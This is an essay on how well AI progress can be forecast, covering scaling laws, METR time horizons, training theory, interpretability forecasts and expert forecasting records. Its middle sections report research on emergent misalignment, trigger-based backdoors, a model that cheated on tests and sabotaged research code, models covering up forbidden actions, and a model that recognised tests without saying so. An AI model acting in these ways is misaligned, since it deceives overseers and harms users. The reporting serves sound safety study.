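If this is right, b depends on the data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates b from two properties of a text: how quickly the connection between two words weakens as they get further apart, and how much easier the next word becomes to guess as the model sees more of the preceding text. The calculation has no adjustable numbers, and its exponents closely matched those measured by training networks on two very different collections of text, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is the nearest thing so far to Newton's derivation of Kepler's laws. But it covers only the case where a shortage of data limits the network, and both collections are tiny compared with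 what companies use.

Other researchers doubt that the data are the cause. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict random walks on a graph, in which each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring point, had errors that followed scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure. *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that general properties of the networks fix the exponents, and that changing the data or the design alters only the other fitted numbers, such as a.

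These explanations give different forecasts of where the laws would fail. If the power law comes from the data, it should change when companies train on a different kind of text, and the error should stop falling when the data contain too few examples of the rarer facts. If the networks determine b, changing the data should shift the line on the graph without changing its slope. Both explanations could be partly right, since one may apply when data are scarce and the other when the network is too small. Nobody has yet shown that either holds for the largest models, so *From Approximation to Emergence* reasonably treats a scaling law as a local description whose slope may change.

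### From error to abilities

People who plan for AI want to know what models will be able to do, not how well they will predict the next word. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, while the largest got about 80% right. If abilities appear this way, forecasters cannot predict them from a smooth fall in next-word error.

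Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
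|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves gradually, but its score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a large set of tests appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

A better measure often turns a jump into a trend. A forecaster who had tracked how often a model got each digit right could have predicted when it would start getting whole answers right. But people usually need the whole answer, so the jump in usefulness is real. A forecaster also has to know beforehand which ability to track. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from much smaller models, but said some other abilities remained hard to predict.

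### METR's time horizons

Forecasters can avoid this problem by fitting a trend to abilities directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve linking success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and the model is usually several times faster.

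The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) estimated that it doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the estimate was 131 days, with an uncertainty range of 107 to 161, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | × 3.6 | × 13 |
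| 131 days | × 6.9 | × 48 |
| 89 days | × 17 | × 290 |

The middle figure has held up well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis, gives 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, if growth is exponential. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's calculations in November, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

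An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and METR's evidence is weakest for long tasks. By January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In March it noted that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the choice of tasks could change a horizon by a factor of two either way. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

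Human task time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour in 2025, so some of the fast growth in those years may have come from models crossing this range.

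METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing, and without slowing, small changes in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a fair reason not to estimate the ceiling, but there may still be one.

The clearest change in the trend so far has been an acceleration. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It suggests that programming and mathematics gained most because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing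 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. People who extended the earlier trend missed this change. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, allowed for some acceleration in her January forecast for the end of 2026, but less than two months later she called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

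METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on tasks a computer can check, but that models did less well on tasks requiring judgment. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, though the newest came close to their standard, while those from a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

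Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is a good reason not to treat a horizon on tidy tasks as a measure of ordinary work, and METR gives the same warning. It is weaker evidence against the trend itself, because Naam's horizons are estimates converted from another index, not METR's own measurements.

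### When an unexplained trend deserves trust

A trend can forecast better than a theory because it includes the effects of causes that nobody has listed. Hoeneisen and Mead could not account for inventions that did not exist yet, but Moore's curve reflected how often engineers invent things. Arguing that AI progress must stop because one known method is nearing its limit may repeat their mistake. A forecaster in 2024, for example, could have been right that training on ever more text was getting expensive and still missed the gains from reinforcement learning.

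A trend is most trustworthy when the forecast goes only a little beyond the tested range. OpenAI had checked its scaling law over a wide range of computing power, so it had good reason to trust the law for a model ten times larger, but would have had much less for one a million times larger. METR's trend covers more than a dozen doublings since 2019, so one or two more would be a modest extension. Extending it to projects that would take a person years means forecasting performance on tasks longer than any in the suite used to estimate the doubling times.

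Even without a full theory, forecasters can ask what a trend needs in order to continue, as Gelsinger did with heat. Suppose the largest training run costs a billion dollars and the cost triples every year. After seven years it would cost about 2.2 trillion dollars, more than any company earns in a year. Growth in spending would therefore have to slow within that time, however closely past spending followed an exponential. AI's abilities might not slow with it, because developers might get more from each dollar. When clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers put several processors on each chip, and computers kept getting faster at any work that could be divided among them.

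## What has the study of neural networks been able to predict?

Researchers can find out far more about a neural network than seismologists can about a fault. They choose its design, its training data and the rule for adjusting its weights (the numbers that change during training). They can also record every weight at every step and repeat the training with one thing changed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that networks are hard to predict because they are complex, not because anything about how they learn is hidden.

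A weather simulation can run faster than the weather unfolds, but calculating exactly how a neural network will learn means training it, so the calculation gives no advance warning. Training a network also doesn't reveal the mechanisms it ends up with, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To forecast how training will go, or how a finished network will respond to untested inputs, researchers need something simpler than the full calculation.

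### Forecasting a training run

At each step of training, a program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets how far they move.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.1 works well with batches of 256 examples, and engineers get enough computers to process 1,024 at a time. Four of the old steps move the weights by 0.1 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄), where each g is the average gradient for one batch. One new step averages over all 1,024 examples, so it moves them by the learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4. The movements are equal if the new learning rate is 0.4, so the engineers can forecast that training at 0.4 will go almost the same way in a quarter of the steps. This assumes that the gradients hardly change over four steps,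 which stops being true if the batches become too large. For adaptive learning rules, which adjust the step size for each weight and are standard for language models, theorists have derived that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size, so here it would only double.

Theory can also forecast sharpness, which engineers never set directly. Sharpness measures how strongly the error curves in its most curved direction. In a simple bowl-shaped curve with sharpness s, a weight at distance x from the lowest point has a gradient of sx. With a learning rate of η, one step moves the weight to (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.02 and s is 90, the weight moves to −0.8x, which is on the other side of the bowl but nearer the bottom. If s is 110, it moves to −1.2x, and each step lands further away. The boundary between these two cases is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 100 in this example.

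By this reasoning, training should fail once the sharpness passes 100. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify small images and found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η, then stayed at or just above it while the error kept falling. The textbook theory was right about the threshold but wrong that training would fail there. A year later Alex Damian and colleagues explained that the jumps from side to side push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Researchers can now forecast from the learning rate where the sharpness will settle, at least when every step uses all the training data, as in these experiments.

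The most valuable forecasts are about networks that are too expensive to experiment on. Developers can try 20 learning rates on a small network but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train, and the best rate for the small network is usually wrong for the large one. To address this problem, theorists studied what happens as a network's layers become infinitely wide. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, the features inside a very wide network hardly change during training, although useful networks learn by changing them. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu found a way to avoid this, mainly by dividing the final layer's starting weights by the width instead of its square root. With this scaling, the best learning rate should stay about the same at any width.

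In 2022 Yang, Hu and their colleagues tested the idea by choosing settings on a network with 40 million weights and using them to train one with 6.7 billion. The large network did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search for settings took 7% as much computation as the final training run. This is probably the clearest case in which a theory of neural networks has justified a forecast well beyond the tested range.

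Theorists can also solve some simplified networks exactly. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved networks whose output is always proportional to their input, and found that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. By their formula, if two patterns start from almost nothing and one is four times as strong as the other, the stronger one takes about 30% as long to reach half its final strength. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. But an exact solution can mislead if it leaves out something important. For example, theorists can calculate the error of networks whose features stay fixed, but the results overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

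Simon and colleagues want to build such results into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Although they are arguing for their own research programme, they admit that theory plays little role in daily practice and that developers still find most methods by trial and error. In cases like sharpness, experimenters noticed the regularity before theorists explained it. Theorists also cannot yet predict how fast a realistic network's error will fall as the network grows, although developers extrapolate such trends successfully.

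Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to describe everything about a network. Error and sharpness, like the pressure of a gas, combine the effects of very many parts. Whether a chatbot will give a certain user dangerous advice depends on what particular parts of the network do, so averages are not enough to predict it.

### Which rule has a network learned?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability can forecast out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning what a network does with inputs unlike those in its training. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The networks could learn either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has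 as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()", so a network could get them all right using either rule.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Changing only a network's random starting weights, or the order in which it saw the examples, sometimes changed the share it rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

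Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads, the components that determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in a string, to forecast which rule the network would follow. On familiar strings, some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. They forecast that a network with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, but 32% of the networks that mostly followed it had no such head.

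A fair baseline is a forecast from the training settings alone, without looking inside the network. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a network that follows the nesting rule higher than one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecast based on | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track the brackets | 0.85 | 0.73 |
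| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's settings alone gave the best forecasts when the forecaster had already seen how networks with those settings turned out. When Li and colleagues withheld every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training), forecasts from the settings alone were barely better than guessing, while looking inside the networks still helped.

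The advantage was smaller in a task where 79 networks turned English statements into questions. Some had attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary verb, such as "does", and 76% of these networks followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences. Judging from the published figures, about 67% of all the networks did so. Always forecasting the grammatical rule would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for forecasts based on the heads.

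Li and colleagues also checked whether the heads in the bracket task caused the behavior they had been used to predict. They removed the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that picked out misplaced brackets then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. But networks whose heads focused on the other positions in the unfamiliar strings followed it more. These heads were therefore useful for forecasting that a network would follow the rule, even though they made it follow the rule less. They may be a side effect of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

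### Forecasting wrong answers from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that forecasts of whether a language model will answer a question correctly are more reliable when based on the parts of the network that cause its answers than on parts that do not. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two amounts. Earlier research had shown that the model compares the price with each amount, and Huang and colleagues could find the internal activity that carries the results of those comparisons.

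Huang and colleagues copied that activity from a new question into the model's processing of questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether the answers changed as the mechanism implied. If the answers did, the model was probably handling the new question in its usual way, so they forecast a correct answer. They then altered the questions in ways that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one.

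| Task and alteration | Model's own confidence | Activity at the end of the question | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, in lira | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different sample answers | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
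| Following an instruction about Harry Potter, with longer text | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The method based on the mechanism did best in eight of the ten settings tested, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. Its forecasts can be only as good as the existing explanation of the task. It had little or no advantage on exam questions, which range from law to algebra, because researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

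The contrast with Li and colleagues' result arises partly because the two forecasts are of different kinds. Li and colleagues had hundreds of similar networks, so they could count how often a pattern accompanied a rule, much as doctors can count how often untreated syphilis leads to paresis. The developers of a large language model have far fewer similar models to compare. They need a sign that stays reliable when the questions change, and a part of the network that produces the answers is a better candidate than one that only accompanies them.

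However, a causal test on familiar inputs can mislead. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A component that seems unimportant in testing may therefore matter in an untested situation.

Forecasting also helps expose explanations that are merely plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they did not correct their statistics for the number of comparisons. The paper reports that several interpretability methods likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights,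 which have learned nothing. Such explanations should fail when used to forecast what a network will do.

### A result that researchers did not expect

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (February 2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it about subjects unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen for the test, about a fifth of the answers were harmful or hostile, including some that said AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6%.

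Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not either if the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, it gave the hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) add that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, so testing only with such requests could also miss the problem.

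Owain Evans led the research that found that fine-tuning a model on bad code affected its answers about the future of humanity. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this. Before publishing, his team asked people to predict the result without telling them that it had already happened, and they did not expect it. Evans called this "a little survey" and gave no figures, so it is weak evidence of how surprised the whole field would have been. The lack of any known earlier prediction is stronger evidence. Researchers already knew what fine-tuning does to the weights and could read every training example, but this knowledge did not lead them to expect the result.

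### Did the explanations predict new cases?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to fine-tuning wearing away a model's earlier safety training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Evans reported in a talk that the effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences, which is when developers teach most safe behaviour. He hypothesises that fine-tuning rewards malicious behaviour in code while nothing encourages the model to behave well elsewhere, so the malicious behaviour spreads.

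In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona" and could use to predict whether a fine-tuned model would misbehave. The pattern became more active when as few as 5% of the training examples were bad, before tests of the model's answers showed any problem. This is a useful early warning, but it requires doing at least part of the fine-tuning first.

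If malice is what spreads, training on other kinds of harmful advice should have the same effect, and training on harmful behaviour that the user has approved should not. Later experiments support both predictions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging research code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the other misbehaviour.

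Researchers also found the effect without fine-tuning, when they put bad examples in a prompt. They suspected that the model was giving its context priority over safety, so they predicted that telling it to put safety first would reduce the effect and that telling it to follow the context would increase it. Both predictions were correct.

But the explanation did not predict every case. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data about unusual tastes also produced misaligned answers. The rate was 5.9% for data about aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for data about a liking for toilet humour and similar things, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. Anyone who thought only malicious data could have this effect would not have predicted these answers.

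These low rates may partly reflect damage to the model. Of 1,200 answers from the model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences, 282 were too incoherent to count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell real misalignment from a general loss of ability, that rates depend on the judge and scoring threshold, and that models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Researchers can now forecast that fine-tuning on harmful examples will often make a model misbehave elsewhere, but they cannot yet reliably forecast how often or in what way.

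### Anthropic's change of priorities

Some interpretability researchers hoped that understanding networks would let them foresee problems. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that reverse-engineering transformers might help researchers anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

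In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company had more urgent uses for the team. It needed to investigate why models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

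*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool Anthropic now uses to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes a pattern of activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

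Researchers who examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found cases in which the model took a situation for a test without saying so. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, test results are a poor basis for forecasting its behaviour in use. Lindsey reports that tools like the ones they used already support Anthropic's monitoring but are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

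In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. In one image network, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. Even if he is right, knowing what a neuron responds to on familiar inputs may not be enough to forecast what it will do on others. In Li and colleagues' networks, a quarter of the attention heads of one kind consistently attended to the opposite positions when the strings were unfamiliar.

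The Anthropic team still wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, and Lindsey lists this among the reasons for its change of approach. But the team no longer treats a complete explanation as the way to make such predictions.

### One model, one training run or the whole field

The successful forecasts so far mostly concern one training run or one model. A developer can choose the learning rate for a large network from experiments on a small one. Researchers who know the mechanism a finished model uses for a task can sometimes forecast which of its answers will be wrong. Forecasts about how a type of training will affect models in general, as with emergent misalignment, are mostly pattern predictions.

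None of this work has yet produced a successful forecast of how AI as a whole will develop, which also depends on what developers invent and how much they spend. Someone who understood Yang and Hu's scaling perfectly in 2021 could have chosen good settings for a much larger network, but could not have used it to predict that reinforcement learning would speed up progress three years later.

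## Have AI experts forecast AI progress better than others?

Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to develop neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts his forecast as missed. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places and still had trouble filling radiologist jobs.

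Hinton said that year that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Networks did get much better at reading images. But knowing how networks learn isn't enough to predict the demand for radiologists, which also depends on how much of their day they spend on other work, whether regulators and insurers accept a program's reading, and how many more scans doctors order once each one gets cheaper.

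People remember this forecast because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how well AI experts forecast. Several groups have since collected forecasts from experts and others before the results were known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages over four months. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

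By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
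| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than AI made, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability.

Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate than those of superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

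Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten "no change", though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat the trend.

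The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe. The median expert had estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. But the institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks. Three years of mostly unrelated questions are a weak test of views about 2100, but neither group can use its tournament record as evidence for its extinction estimate.

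### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, began asking its readers to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
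|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

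These forecasts predicted the test scores well. The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and far off only on Cybench, where some people had expected developers to avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was months old. The companies were already earning about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it actually grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still much too low. The respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

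People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast AI's test scores no better than people who expected it later. Someone can expect AI to score highly on tests soon and still think that high scores are weak evidence of when it will replace workers.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a larger project in which 339 experts forecast AI's progress and effects. Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same new set of questions to the experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Few of the outcomes are known yet, but most of the known ones were higher or came sooner than people expected.

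In the fourth set, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, collected later results and compared them with its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

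| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Programming test, 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

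Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what company heads predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Their record looks worse on AI Forecast Ledger, which counts as missed Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss.

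### When would AI solve a famous mathematical problem?

The biggest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of its kind at the time. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054.

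In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, and a computer has checked every step. The researchers' median forecast was therefore about 28 years too late.

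LEAP's forecasters did little better with newer information. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers, so expertise made no visible difference. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as fantasy.

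Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the question's wording and the year of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for machines that can do most human jobs moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When researchers were asked about "full automation of labor" instead, their median date was more than 69 years later. If they had settled forecasts, a change in wording would not shift their answers that much.

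Only about 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and they may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that a comparable survey had a 4% response rate, and that AI Impacts worked to reduce non-response bias. That is a fair defence of the survey as a record of opinion, but a representative group of researchers can still be wrong about the future.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The scenario was unusually easy to check because it gave many dates and numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by comparing the speed of events with the speed in the scenario. If something takes twelve months instead of the scenario's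 six, the pace is 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July.

The individual results behind the average vary widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Todd adds that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

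The overall figure also depends on the method. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 70–90%, but it left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so part of the rise may come from the choice of questions. It also acknowledges that the scenario was clearly wrong in predicting that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by then.

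Forecasters who predict progress 25% too fast during a period of rapid change have still done well, especially when most others predicted it too slow. The scenario also described the path its writers thought most likely, and they considered delays more likely than faster progress. Lifland's own median date for AI that codes better than the best people was 2030.

### How forecasts changed in 2026

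Those authors have changed their forecasts several times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that they moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

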